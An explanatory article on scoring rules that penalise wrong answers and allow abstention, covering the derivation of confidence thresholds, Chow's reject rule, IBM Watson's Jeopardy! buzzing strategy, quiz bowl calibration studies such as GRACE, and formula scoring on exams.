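# Scoring rules that penalise wrong answers and allow abstention

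## How a penalty for wrong answers sets a confidence threshold

Some tests give points for a right answer, take points away for a wrong one, and give nothing (or a small fixed credit) for no answer. Quiz shows, school exams, forecasting contests and benchmarks for AI systems have used such rules. On every question, the test-taker must pick the most likely answer and decide whether to give it. Abstention means declining to answer, whether by leaving a blank, not pressing the buzzer or saying "I don't know". The survey *Know Your Limits* (2025), by Wen, Yao and colleagues, also counts an AI system's refusals for safety reasons as abstention, but a penalty for wrong answers affects only abstention that comes from doubt.

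Suppose a quizmaster asks for the capital of Australia, and a contestant is 60% sure that it is Canberra. Under plain accuracy, a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, so she should answer, because answering earns 0.6 points on average and silence earns nothing. If the quizmaster takes off 1 point for an error, answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average, which is still better than silence. If the penalty is 3 points, the average drops to 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so she should stay silent even though she is still 60% sure.

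### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that the test-taker's best answer is right, and let the penalty L be the number of points that a wrong answer costs when a right answer earns 1 and abstention earns 0. The expected score from answering is

p − L(1 − p).

Answering beats abstention when this is above zero. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, or

p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the threshold t, the confidence above which answering has a higher expected score than abstaining. At exactly t, the two scores are equal. A test-setter who wants a particular threshold can set the penalty to L = t/(1 − t).

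| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score from answering when 60% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1/4 | 20% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

In the table, each wrong answer cancels L right answers. At L = 3, a test-taker needs three right answers for every wrong one to break even, which is 75% accuracy. At L = 1, the total is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. At L = 1/4, a blind guess among five options breaks even on average. The penalty rises steeply at high thresholds, and a 99% threshold requires a penalty of 99 points. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula but prints a penalty of 2 beside the 75% threshold, where the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 sets a threshold of about 67%.

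The penalty also affects how many points a test-taker loses by misjudging whether to answer. The expected score from answering is (1 + L)(p − t), where L is the penalty, p is the test-taker's confidence and t is the threshold. Answering when confidence is two percentage points below the threshold loses an average of 0.04 points if the threshold is 50% and 0.2 points if it is 90%.

With no penalty, the expected score from answering is p, so a guess never scores worse than abstaining and scores better on average whenever it has any chance of being right. On a hundred four-option questions, someone who knows nothing can expect 25 points from guessing and gets none from abstaining. Kalai and colleagues state formally that under right-or-wrong marking, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about which answers the marker will accept. They also imagine two language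 models with the same knowledge, one that says when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The one that guesses has higher accuracy, but its whole lead comes from lucky guesses, and its wrong guesses lose no points. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that AI benchmarks should state a penalty for wrong answers.

### Rewarding abstention instead

A test-setter who dislikes negative marks can create the same incentive by giving credit for abstention. The penalty scale gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstention and −L for a wrong answer. Adding L to all three scores and then dividing by 1 + L changes them to 1, L/(1 + L) and 0. The credit for abstention, L/(1 + L), equals the confidence threshold t. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p on this scale, so the test-taker should answer when p is greater than t.

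Suppose a student sits a hundred questions with L = 3, gets 60 right and 10 wrong, and leaves 30 blank. She scores 60 − 3 × 10 = 30 on the penalty scale and 60 + 0.75 × 30 = 82.5 on the abstention-reward scale. Adding 3 points for each of the hundred questions and dividing by 4 converts the first score to the second: (30 + 300)/4 = 82.5. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting 300 converts it back.

The two totals look very different, so it helps to compare each with the score for a blank answer sheet. This always-abstain baseline is 0 on the penalty scale and t per question on the abstention-reward scale, or 75 points out of 100 in this example. A student who scores 72 on the abstention-reward scale has therefore done worse than one who left every question blank.

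Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, puts the equivalence more generally. Any three rewards fix a threshold, provided that a right answer earns more than abstention and a wrong answer earns no more than abstention:

t = (reward for abstention − reward for a wrong answer) / (reward for a right answer − reward for a wrong answer).

An exam that gives 4 marks for a right answer, 0 for a blank and −1 for an error has a confidence threshold of t = (0 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 20%, the same as one that gives 1 mark for a right answer, 0 for a blank and −1/4 for an error. Two marking schemes with the same t also rank any group of test-takers in the same order, as long as everyone faces the same number of questions. If the number of questions varies, adding a constant to the score for each question changes people's totals by different amounts, which can change their order.

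### Calibration, coverage and the empty answer sheet

The threshold's usefulness depends on how well calibrated the test-taker is, meaning how closely their stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a calibrated person gives a batch of answers 70% confidence, 70% of those answers are right. Calibration is different from knowledge. Ravikumar compares a model that is right 70% of the time and always 95% confident with one that is right 50% of the time and always 50% confident. Only the second model is calibrated, although it is right less often.

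Two further numbers describe what a test-taker did with that confidence. Coverage is the share of questions answered, and accuracy on answered questions is the share of those answers that were right. Writing a for that accuracy, the average score per question on the penalty scale is

coverage × (1 + L) × (a − t).

So a test-taker scores higher than one who always abstains exactly when their accuracy on the questions they answer is above the threshold. At a given accuracy, higher coverage makes the gain or loss larger but doesn't change which it is.

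A candidate faces a hundred questions with L = 3, so t = 75%. He has no idea about 40 of them and leaves those blank. He feels 90% sure of each of the other 60 and answers them all, but he gets 42 right and 18 wrong, an accuracy of 70%. His score is 42 − 54 = −12, while a blank sheet would have scored 0. He would have scored 42 with no penalty and 24 with a penalty of 1, so only under the penalty of 3 does his overconfidence leave him worse off than if he had answered nothing.

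A second candidate has the same 60 answers and knows that about 70% of them are right, but cannot tell which. She is calibrated, and because 70% is below the threshold, she abstains on everything and scores 0. A third candidate, also with the same answers, knows that 20 of them are 90% reliable (18 right, 2 wrong) and the other 40 are only 60% reliable (24 right, 16 wrong). He gives only the 20 and scores 18 − 6 = 12. Calibration kept the second candidate from losing points, but to gain any she also needed to distinguish her more reliable answers from the rest.

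Underconfidence does less damage than overconfidence. If a person's answers are always at least as reliable as she thinks, she will answer only when her true chance of being right is above the threshold. She passes up points on the questions she needlessly skips, but her expected score cannot fall below the baseline.

Ravikumar rescored the published results of eight language models from 2024 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. At penalties of 1 and 2, every model scored below zero, the score for an empty sheet. The highest accuracy on answered questions was 47.0%, from OpenAI's o1-preview, which is below even the 50% threshold set by a penalty of 1. GPT-4o got 38.2% of all the questions right and 60.8% wrong, while Claude 3 Haiku got 5.1% right and 19.6% wrong. With a penalty of 1, Haiku ranks higher (−14.5 points per hundred questions against −22.6) because it answered far fewer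 questions, although it was less accurate on those it did answer. When every model scores below zero, a ranking by score can reward abstaining more than knowledge, and readers need to see coverage and accuracy alongside the score to notice this.

### Chow's reject rule

Engineers faced the same decision when they built machines to read print. A machine that reads the numerals on a cheque can either identify a smudged character or reject it and send it for a rescan or to a human inspector. C. K. Chow derived a rule for rejection in 1957 at the Burroughs Corporation, and gave it its classic form at IBM in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Ashok Agrawala's anthology *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both papers. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2023) credits the 1970 paper as the pioneering work on the subject.

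Chow's machine works out, for each possible character, the probability that it is the one on the page. It takes the largest of these probabilities and rejects the character if that probability is too low. The cut-off comes from three costs. Chow's threshold is

(cost of a rejection − cost of a correct reading) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct reading),

and the machine answers when its top probability is at least 1 minus this number. Chow's threshold is thus the amount of doubt that the machine may tolerate, where t is the amount of confidence it needs. A penalty of 3 corresponds to costs of −1 for a correct reading, 0 for a rejection and 3 for an error. Chow's threshold is then 1/4, and the machine answers from 75% upwards, as before.

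Chow showed that no other rule with the same error rate rejects fewer characters. The 1970 paper also compares the errors prevented by rejecting more characters with the correct readings lost. With a 75% cut-off, the machine would have correctly read three in four of the characters it only just rejects, so rejecting a hundred more of them prevents 25 errors but loses 75 correct readings. At 3 points per error, the gain and loss are equal, which is why the cut-off is 75%. With a 90% cut-off, a hundred such rejections prevent only 10 errors. Chow remarks that this fits practical experience, in which removing the last few errors generally takes an excessive number of rejections.

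If the machine's probabilities are calibrated, its error rate on the characters it accepts equals the average probability it assigns to being wrong about them. An engineer can therefore calculate the error rate without checking any answers, which Chow valued because finding errors meant paying people to look for them. An engineer can also test the probabilities by comparing the observed trade-off between errors and rejections with the predicted one. If they differ, something is wrong with the model that produced the probabilities.

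### What the derivation assumes

The threshold formula assumes a test-taker who wants the highest expected score, but people often want something else, such as a pass. On an exam with a penalty of 9, a student might be one point short of the pass mark with one question left and be 30% sure of her answer. Answering would lower her expected score by 6 points, but she should still do it, because she will certainly fail if she leaves it blank. A student who is exactly on the pass mark should leave the last question blank even if he is 95% sure, because he doesn't need another point and a wrong answer would make him fail.

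It also assumes that the test-taker knows p, though only well enough to tell which side of the threshold it falls on. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a classifier that should answer above 80% doesn't need to know whether the true figure is over 88% or over 96%. But errors near the threshold can change the decision, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that in real problems the probabilities behind Chow's rule are usually unknown. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, Fumera and colleagues showed that Chow's single threshold stops being optimal once the probability estimates contain errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each class of object and reported better results on remote-sensing images. Similarly, a student who tends to be overconfident in history and underconfident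 in chemistry could require a stronger feeling of certainty before answering history questions.

The threshold also depends on the assumption that the marker scores each question separately and adds up the results. The test-taker can then apply it one question at a time, even if the answers are likely to be right or wrong together, because expected scores still add. The assumption fails if the total cannot fall below zero, because a candidate with a score of zero and one question left can guess without risking a lower score. A time limit also links the questions, since minutes spent on one are not available for the next.

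A single penalty treats all errors as equally bad. Chow's 1957 method instead lets each possible confusion have its own penalty. Chow observed that reading a 4 as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a 9, presumably because a stray asterisk in a sum of money is easier to notice. The method calculates the expected penalty for every reading and for a rejection, then chooses the option with the lowest. When penalties differ, the machine's confidence in its best answer is not enough to decide whether to give that answer, because the decision also depends on which mistakes are likely.

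## Quiz games: Jeopardy!, IBM's Watson and quiz bowl

In the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*, three contestants face a board of 30 clues, five in each of six categories, with dollar values that rise with difficulty. One contestant picks a clue, and after the host reads it aloud, the first to press a hand-held button, or "buzz in", gets to answer. A right answer adds the clue's value to that contestant's score. A wrong answer deducts the same amount and lets the others try the clue on the "rebound". A contestant who doesn't buzz neither gains nor loses. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) point out in *Building Watson* that these rules make it important for players to "know what they know".

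If the clue's value counts as one point, the penalty L is 1 and the threshold is 50%.

Much of what is known about playing well under this rule comes from Watson, a computer system that IBM built to compete on the show. Watson played more than a hundred practice games against former contestants. In February 2011 it beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, arguably the two best human players, in a televised two-game match, scoring 77,147 points to their 24,000 and 21,600.

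### How Watson estimated its confidence

Watson had about three seconds to compute an answer and the probability that it was right. It first searched its stored texts and databases for possible answers, and usually found several hundred. Hundreds of algorithms then scored the evidence for each candidate. For a clue about who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, Watson's two leading candidates were Thoreau and Cervantes. An algorithm that compared dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817.

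Each candidate thus ended up with a long list of scores. Watson multiplied each score by a weight and added up the results to get a single evidence score E, which it converted into a probability with the logistic function:

confidence = 1/(1 + e^(−E)).

An evidence score of 0 gives a confidence of 50%, a score of 2 gives 88%, and a score of −2 gives 12%. IBM trained the weights on about 25,000 previously aired clues with known answers, so that right answers tended to get high confidence and wrong answers low confidence. Murdock and Tesauro report in *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson* that the team also tried decision trees, neural networks and other methods, but that this fairly simple model worked best.

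To judge Watson's confidence estimates, the team plotted precision (accuracy on the clues it answered) against coverage (the share of clues it answered). Lowering the confidence threshold makes a system answer more clues, usually with lower precision. Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary systems that would each get 40% of the clues right if they answered them all. One has perfect confidence estimates, so when it answers only the half of the clues it is most confident about, 80% of its answers are right. The other's confidence estimates are unrelated to whether its answers are right, so its precision is 40% however many clues it answers.

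Under the *Jeopardy!* rule, with a hundred clues of equal value, the system with perfect estimates could answer only the 40 it knows and score 40. The other would score −20 if it answered everything, and its best policy would be never to buzz.

IBM's earlier question-answering system, PIQUANT, was close to that second case. Its precision was 13% across all *Jeopardy!* clues and 47% on the 5% where it was most confident, which is still slightly below the 50% threshold. By the end of 2008, Watson could answer 70% of clues with about 70% precision, and by 2010 its precision at that coverage was about 85%. On a hundred one-point clues, that improvement would raise the score from 28 to 49.

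Ferrucci and colleagues analysed nearly 2,000 past games. The winners typically answered 40% to 50% of the clues with 85% to 95% precision. Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004, answered 62% with 92% precision. The share of clues answered understates what these players knew, because they could answer only when they beat two rivals to the button. Watson's curve came from tests with no rivals.

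Computers can now do better on these clues than Watson did. According to *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026), *Jeopardy!* has become a saturated benchmark for language models, meaning that it no longer distinguishes the stronger models from one another.

### Why 50% is only a default

For most of a game, Watson buzzed when its confidence was above roughly 50%. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2013) give the fullest account of this choice in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*. They had no proof that 50% was the best threshold, but they knew it maximised Watson's expected score.

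Many of the former contestants who played practice games against Watson were surprised that the threshold was so low, and some objected strongly. They seem to have sensed, correctly, that a player who buzzes at 50% confidence falls behind on average, because her own expected change is zero and an opponent may pick up the clue if she is wrong. Staying silent is worse, because her expected change is still zero and both opponents can try the clue without competition from her. Abstaining therefore lowers a player's chance of winning, even though it scores 0 points.

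Tesauro and colleagues worked out what this does to the threshold. They measured everything in percentage points of the chance of winning the game, compared with a clue that nobody answers. Let G be the gain from a right answer, and let N be the change if the player stays silent. N is negative because the opponents may score. Early in the game, a wrong answer costs about as much as a right one gains. It also leaves the clue to the opponents, which costs roughly as much as silence would have. A player with confidence c should therefore buzz when

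cG + (1 − c)(N − G) ≥ N,

which simplifies to

c ≥ G/(2G − N).

Because N is negative, the denominator is larger than 2G and the threshold is below 50%, the value it would have if N were zero. For a $1,000 clue in the first round, simulated games between average contestants gave a G of about 3.25 percentage points and an N of about −0.96, so the threshold is 3.25/7.46, or 43.6%.

The general formula t = L/(1 + L) gives the same result once the loss from staying silent is counted. Compared with staying silent, a right answer gains 3.25 + 0.96 = 4.21 percentage points, because it also keeps the opponents from scoring, and a wrong answer loses 3.25. The effective penalty L is therefore 3.25/4.21, or 0.77, which gives a threshold t of 43.6%.

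The calculation leaves out cases in which the player presses the button but an opponent is faster, because her attempt then makes no difference.

### Rebounds

Tesauro and colleagues also computed thresholds by simulating the rest of the game from every possible outcome of a clue. A clue has 20 possible outcomes, since each player can gain, lose or stay level but at most one can gain. They started from a typical early position, with scores of 1,800, −600 and 1,000, and ran 800,000 trials. They ran the simulation once with contestants who tend to know and miss the same clues, as real ones do, and once with contestants whose knowledge is unrelated.

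| Clue value | Contestants' knowledge | First buzz | After one opponent is wrong | After both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | overlapping | 44% | 67–68% | 78% |
| $1,000 | unrelated | 44% | 49–50% | 53% |
| $200 | overlapping | 42% | 68–69% | 83% |
| $200 | unrelated | 42% | 47–48% | 54% |

The first-buzz threshold is lower for $200 clues because they are easier, which makes an opponent more likely to answer correctly if the player stays silent.

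On a rebound, fewer opponents can take advantage of a player's silence. When both have already answered wrongly, nobody else can score, and her threshold for buzzing returns to 50%. This follows from a simple approximation by Tesauro and colleagues, which measures a player's standing as twice her own score minus the sum of her two opponents' scores, in units of the clue's value. After both opponents answer wrongly, her standing has improved by 2 if she stays silent, by 4 if she answers correctly and by 0 if she answers wrongly. Silence is halfway between the other two outcomes, so she should buzz if she is more likely to be right than wrong.

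That explains the small rise for contestants with unrelated knowledge. The rise is much larger for realistic contestants because their opponents' mistakes are evidence about the clue. If two good players have missed it, it is probably harder than it looked, and the third player's answer is less likely to be right than she thought. In the simulations, a contestant who starts out 80% sure should be only 50% sure after hearing two wrong answers. The thresholds in the table refer to her confidence before she heard those answers. A player who lowers her confidence before deciding whether to buzz on a rebound can therefore keep using a threshold of about 50%.

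A wrong answer can also help the next player. If a clue asks for a university in New Jersey and an opponent wrongly says Princeton, the answer is almost certainly Rutgers. Tesauro and colleagues call this the tip-off effect. In their records of past games, it was weaker than contestants' tendency to miss the same clues, and accuracy fell on rebounds. The effect still weakens the case for speculative first buzzes, because a wrong guess may give the answer away, as Watson's wrong answers at around 50% confidence often did. Watson was also slightly overconfident in that range. For both reasons, Tesauro and colleagues thought a 50% buzzing threshold may have been prudent, even though their simulations favoured a lower one.

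All of these thresholds depend on the simulator, which treated each clue as a set of random draws, with frequencies taken from about 3,000 past episodes, and ignored the clue's wording. An average contestant in the model tries to buzz on 61% of clues and is right on 87% of those. Before Watson played 55 practice games against former champions, the simulator predicted that Watson would win 72.4% of them, and it won 70.9%. This is good evidence that the simulator modelled the game as a whole well, but it doesn't test the buzz thresholds.

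It is hard to tell how far human contestants depart from the optimal confidence thresholds for buzzing, because a player who chose to stay silent looks the same in the records as one who pressed the button too late. Tesauro and colleagues suspected that most people buzz only when their confidence is safely above 50%, and that they are no more careful on rebounds, after an opponent has answered wrongly. If so, people are slightly too cautious on first buzzes and too bold on rebounds.

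### Maximising points and maximising the chance of winning

So far, trying to score points and trying to win have led to thresholds a few percentage points apart on a first buzz, but near the end of a game they can lead to opposite decisions. The game ends with a single clue, Final Jeopardy, on which each contestant can bet up to her whole score. A contestant can at most double her score there, so a leader with more than twice the score of each opponent can guarantee a win. Players call this a lockout.

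Suppose that Watson has 4,000 points, its opponents have 10,000 and 2,000, and the last clue before Final Jeopardy is worth 1,200. If Watson stays silent, it can't win, because doubling its score would bring it to only 8,000. Even if the leader answers wrongly and drops to 8,800, the leader can stay ahead by betting nothing. If Watson buzzes and is right, it has 5,200 and could still win by doubling that to 10,400. It should therefore buzz even at 10% confidence. Doing so lowers its expected score by 960 points, but it would otherwise be certain to lose. Tesauro and colleagues call this a desperation buzz.

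A leader can be in the reverse position. Take a contestant with 21,000 points whose opponents have 9,000 and 4,000, with $1,200 again at stake on the last clue. If she stays silent, she is certain to win, because her closest rival can at best answer correctly, reach 10,200 and double it to 20,400. If she buzzes and is wrong, she drops to 19,800, and a rival who then answers correctly can overtake her. At 95% confidence, buzzing would add 1,080 points to her expected score, but it can only reduce her chance of winning. Lenchner explains in *Knowing what it knows* that Watson was programmed to stay silent, however confident it was, if it was ahead and could lose only by buzzing and being wrong.

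A human champion got a similar decision wrong in a practice game. Before the last clue before Final Jeopardy, worth $2,000, Watson had 25,200 points and the champion had 12,800. Watson buzzed first, answered wrongly and fell to 23,200. The champion now had more than half of Watson's score, so he could still win in Final Jeopardy. But he then buzzed, also answered wrongly and dropped to 10,800, which was less than half of Watson's score and guaranteed Watson the win. According to Tesauro and colleagues, a right answer would not have improved his chances in Final Jeopardy.

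In some positions, a leader should also buzz however low its confidence. In another practice game, Watson had 28,000 points against 13,500 and 12,800, with an $800 clue left. A right answer would have secured the win. After a wrong answer, an opponent would still have needed to answer the clue correctly to stay in the game, just as if Watson had not buzzed. Watson had nothing to lose by guessing, so its best confidence threshold was zero.

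Small differences in score can therefore change the threshold a lot. When Watson's opponents had $13,000 and $6,600 and a $2,000 clue remained, its best threshold was 12% if its own score was just below $13,000 and 65% if it was just above. The threshold jumps because a player just behind a rival has much to gain from one more right answer, but once ahead risks losing that position with a wrong one.

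For the televised match, IBM changed Watson's goal again, because second place carried a larger prize than third. Watson maximised its probability of finishing first plus half its probability of finishing second. Each of these goals leads to different thresholds for answering, even though the penalty for a wrong answer is the same. Forecasting contests that reward only the top places raise the same problem.

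Tesauro and colleagues guessed, conservatively and without direct data, that these endgame buzzing calculations raised Watson's win rate by only 0.5 to 1 percentage point. In simulations, all of Watson's strategic improvements together, including better betting and clue selection, raised its win rate from 50% to 70%.

### When the player sets the stake

On most clues, the contestant decides whether to answer, and the stake is the clue's value on the board. On a few, the contestant must answer but chooses the stake. Three clues in each game are hidden "Daily Doubles". Before answering, the contestant who picks one bets at least $5 and at most her current score or the highest clue value in the round, whichever is greater. In Final Jeopardy, the contestants bet after seeing only the category.

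If a player has probability p of being right, a bet of w changes their expected score by (2p − 1)w. A player who cared only about expected points would therefore bet the maximum when p was above 50% and the minimum when it was below. Moderate bets make sense only because the aim is to win the game. Tesauro describes in *Watson's wagering strategies* how Watson estimated its chance of winning for every legal bet.

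Tesauro and colleagues found that people usually bet too little on Daily Doubles. In one broadcast game, a contestant with 10,400 points faced opponents with 11,400 and 9,400 and bet $1,000. They estimated that if the contestant was 70% sure of getting the clue right, this bet gave a 36.6% chance of winning the game, while betting everything would have given 49.9%. After betting everything, the contestant would have had a 70% chance of winning with a right answer and about a 3% chance with a wrong one.

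A deliberate wrong answer can occasionally improve a player's chance of winning. The puzzle editor Peter Gordon sent the Watson team a position in which Watson has $6,000, its opponents have $10,000 and −$1,000, and the last clue before Final Jeopardy is a Daily Double. He advised betting $1,000 and answering wrong on purpose, which would leave Watson with exactly half the leader's score. The leader's safest play would then be to bet nothing, and Watson could tie for first place, which counts as a win, by betting everything and answering Final Jeopardy correctly. If Watson instead bet heavily on the Daily Double to take the lead, it would need to get both clues right.

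### Quiz bowl: when to answer

Quiz bowl is a team game popular in American schools and universities. Unlike *Jeopardy!* contestants, players can interrupt a question before the reader has finished, so they must decide when to buzz as well as whether to. Each starter question, or "tossup", is a series of clues about one answer, arranged from hard to easy. A player who waits will be more confident, but an opponent may buzz first.

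In the matches described below, a right answer earned 10 points and a wrong interruption lost 5. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes another disadvantage of a wrong answer under the usual rules. A team gets only one chance at each tossup, so a wrong answer prevents the player's teammates from answering and loses the team the bonus questions that follow. The other team can then listen to the remaining clues without competition.

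Taken alone, the 10 and −5 amount to a penalty of 1/2 and a threshold of one third. But a player who stays silent on an early clue hasn't given up the question, and the chance to answer it later has a value of its own. If that chance is worth V points on average, she should buzz now only when 10p − 5(1 − p) is greater than V, which means when

p > (5 + V)/15.

Suppose that she expects to be 90% sure after the next clue, when buzzing would be worth 8.5 points on average. If there is a 30% chance that an opponent buzzes correctly before then, waiting is worth 0.7 × 8.5, or about 6 points, and she should buzz now only if she is at least 73% sure. Against a stronger team, with a 70% chance of buzzing correctly first, waiting is worth about 2.6 points and the threshold falls to 50%. She should therefore take more risks against better opponents. This calculation counts only her own points. Including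 the points that opponents would gain after her mistake would raise the threshold, and including those they would gain while she waits would lower it.

A quiz can also award fewer points for later answers. In a survey of players that accompanied one quiz bowl study, a right answer earned 20 points at the very start of the question, falling steadily to zero at the end, while a wrong answer always lost 5. Because the penalty stays fixed as the reward shrinks, the confidence needed to justify answering rises. Ignoring the option to wait, answering gains points on average only if the chance of being right is above 20% at the start, 33% halfway through, 50% after three quarters of the clues and 71% after nine tenths.

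This makes an AI system's play harder to summarise than in a quiz where it either answers or doesn't. *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (2026), about a system for the quiz bowl contest QANTA 2026, lists three main measures for tossups: expected score, precision when buzzing, and how far into the question the system buzzed. A system can achieve excellent precision by waiting for the easy clues, but by then a good human team would already have answered.

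### GRACE: comparing models with human players

That survey comes from *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025), which used quiz bowl to compare the calibration of language models with that of people. Its benchmark has 243 questions, each with about five sentences of clues. Experienced quiz bowl writers wrote the questions in an editor that showed the answer and confidence of the language model GPT-3.5 after every sentence. They aimed to keep the model from finding the right answer before the second-to-last sentence, while making sure that most human players could answer by the end.

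Seventeen human teams then played 55 matches against a model and 38 against each other in three live competitions. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o and the much smaller Mistral-7b-Instruct. Sung and colleagues had computed each model's best guess at every point in a question beforehand, so the models did not have to process the spoken questions. They had also computed a confidence for each guess from the probabilities that the model gave to its words. When this confidence passed a fixed threshold, a buzzer sounded and the moderator announced the model's answer.

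One question asked for Van Gogh's self-portraits. GPT-4o buzzed during the second sentence with "Rodin statues" and lost 5 points. The human team waited until the last sentence, which mentions a Dutch artist, and earned 10. Both GPT models often buzzed with wrong answers, and did so much more often than the human teams, especially early in the question. One player said the models knew a lot but "were quite bad at gauging how well they knew something". Players also noticed answers that no person would have given, such as "Fermat's Little Theorem" for a work of philosophy.

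To separate knowledge from judgement, Sung and colleagues also asked fifteen players to write down a guess after every clue and say whether they would buzz. When their guess was right, the players chose to buzz more than half the time for most of the question, while the models stayed below 45%. When the guess was wrong, the models were usually more likely than the players to buzz. Most players were less accurate than the best models for much of the question, so knowledge alone doesn't explain the difference.

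Two features of the design put the models at a disadvantage. The writers had built the questions to mislead a language model, and unsurprisingly the questions misled related models too. After 60% of the clues, GPT-4's best guess was right on 31% of GRACE questions, compared with 80% on an older set of quiz bowl questions that were also meant to be hard for computers. Sung and colleagues also chose the buzzing thresholds using ordinary questions, where a confident guess is more likely to be right. A model with a threshold suited to GRACE would have buzzed with fewer wrong answers.

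The best quarter of the human teams were far ahead of every model, but GPT-4o had a slightly better ratio of right to wrong buzzes than the human players in every subject. In the online part of QANTA's *2024 Human vs. Computer Competition*, which used the same three models, GPT-4o won 8 of its 11 games against human teams, GPT-4 won 4 of 9, and Mistral lost all 12. A player who knows enough can evidently win despite some wrong buzzes when each loses only half as many points as a right one gains.

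### The CalScore formula

Sung and colleagues summarised each model's performance in a number they call CalScore, where lower is better. For each point t in a question, let g be 1 if the model's guess is right and −1 if it is wrong, and let c be the model's confidence in that guess, from 0 to 1. The product gc is high for a confident right guess and low for a confident wrong one. The formula multiplies this by 1 − h, where h stands for the share of human teams that have already answered correctly, so the model's guesses count most while people are still unsure. It then averages over the whole question:

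CalScore = 1 − r(average of (1 − h)gc).

The function r rescales the average to run from 0 to 1. A natural choice for values between −1 and 1 is r(x) = (1 + x)/2, which the following example uses.

| Point in the question | Human teams already right (h) | Model's guess | Confidence (c) | (1 − h)gc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | wrong | 0.8 | −0.80 |
| 2 | 20% | wrong | 0.8 | −0.64 |
| 3 | 50% | right | 0.9 | 0.45 |
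| 4 | 80% | right | 0.9 | 0.18 |

The average of the last column is about −0.20, which gives a CalScore of 0.60. Without the human weighting, the score would be 0.475. The weighting hurts the model's score because its mistakes came early, when people could not have corrected them, and its right answers came after many teams already knew the answer. A model that reported zero confidence throughout, the equivalent of handing in a blank answer sheet, would get 0.5.

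Sung and colleagues tested six models from 2023 and 2024. They got each model's confidence both by asking it to state a probability and by using its word probabilities. The results below also include the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right guess counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better on both measures.

| Model | Brier, stated | CalScore, stated | Brier, word probabilities | CalScore, word probabilities |
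|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.274 | 0.588 | 0.380 | 0.684 |
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.604 | 0.341 | 0.661 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.373 | 0.719 | 0.323 | 0.679 |
| Llama-2-70b | 0.490 | 0.803 | 0.774 | 0.921 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.623 | 0.843 | 0.302 | 0.718 |
| Mistral-7b | 0.716 | 0.881 | 0.553 | 0.846 |

All twelve Brier scores in the table are worse than the 0.25 a model would get by giving every guess 50% confidence. If r is the simple rescaling above, all twelve CalScores are also worse than the 0.5 a model would get with zero confidence.

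CalScore is less suited to measuring calibration in the strict sense. If a guess has probability p of being right, the expected value of gc is (2p − 1)c, which is highest at full confidence when p is above 50% and at zero confidence when p is below 50%. A model that is right 70% of the time would therefore improve its expected CalScore by claiming to be certain, although reporting 70% confidence would be perfectly calibrated. CalScore also rewards knowledge directly, since a perfect score requires being right, fully confident and ahead of every human team throughout. It is better understood as measuring how much a model's confident answers would help a person who doesn't yet know the answer.

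For the human weighting, Sung and colleagues calculate h as the share of the human teams' buzzes so far that were right. If only one team has buzzed and it was right, h is already 100%, even though the other teams may not know the answer. They report that every model does worse on CalScore than on the unweighted version, and take this as a sign that the unweighted version misses errors. But part of the gap arises because the formula gives less weight to the late clues, where the models are most often right.

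Quiz bowl organisers have since dealt with badly calibrated machines more directly, by letting human teammates mute them. In the games described in *AI, Take the Wheel*, people and AI systems play on the same team. Because a wrong buzz by the AI shuts out its human teammates, they may mute it before the game or after any round of tossup and bonus questions, which stops it from buzzing for the rest of the game. The humans still see its suggestions on bonus questions, where the team can discuss an answer before giving it.

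## School and university exams that deduct marks for wrong answers

On a multiple-choice exam with five options per question, a student who knows nothing can get about a fifth of the marks by guessing. When such exams came into wide use, many educators thought these marks were undeserved, and they noticed that scores were higher than on comparable short-answer tests. *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* (Frary, 1988) describes how test-makers responded by deducting a fraction of a mark for each wrong answer. Specialists in educational measurement call this formula scoring.

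### How formula scoring works

The size of the fraction comes from a simple picture of a student who either knows the answer or picks blindly. On five-option questions, a blind guesser is right about once for every four errors, so taking off a quarter of a mark for each error cancels the lucky hit. With k options, the deduction is 1/(k − 1), and the total is

score = right answers − wrong answers/(k − 1).

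On a test of 50 five-option questions, a student with 25 right, 12 wrong and 13 blank scores 25 − 12/4 = 22.

With a penalty of L = 1/(k − 1), the formula t = L/(1 + L) gives a threshold of t = 1/k, the chance that a blind guess is right. The threshold is 20% with five options and 25% with four. On a true-or-false test, the deduction is a whole mark and the threshold is 50%, as on a *Jeopardy!* clue.

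Most students know something about a question even when they can't answer it. If a student can rule out one of five options, her chance of guessing right rises to 25%, which is above the break-even threshold, so she should guess.

| Options ruled out, of five | Chance of guessing right | Average marks from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.06 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.38 |

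These gains are small for one question but add up over an exam. In one of Frary's exercises, a student rules out two options on each of 24 questions and guesses among the other three. On average she gets 8 right and 16 wrong, and gains 4 marks.

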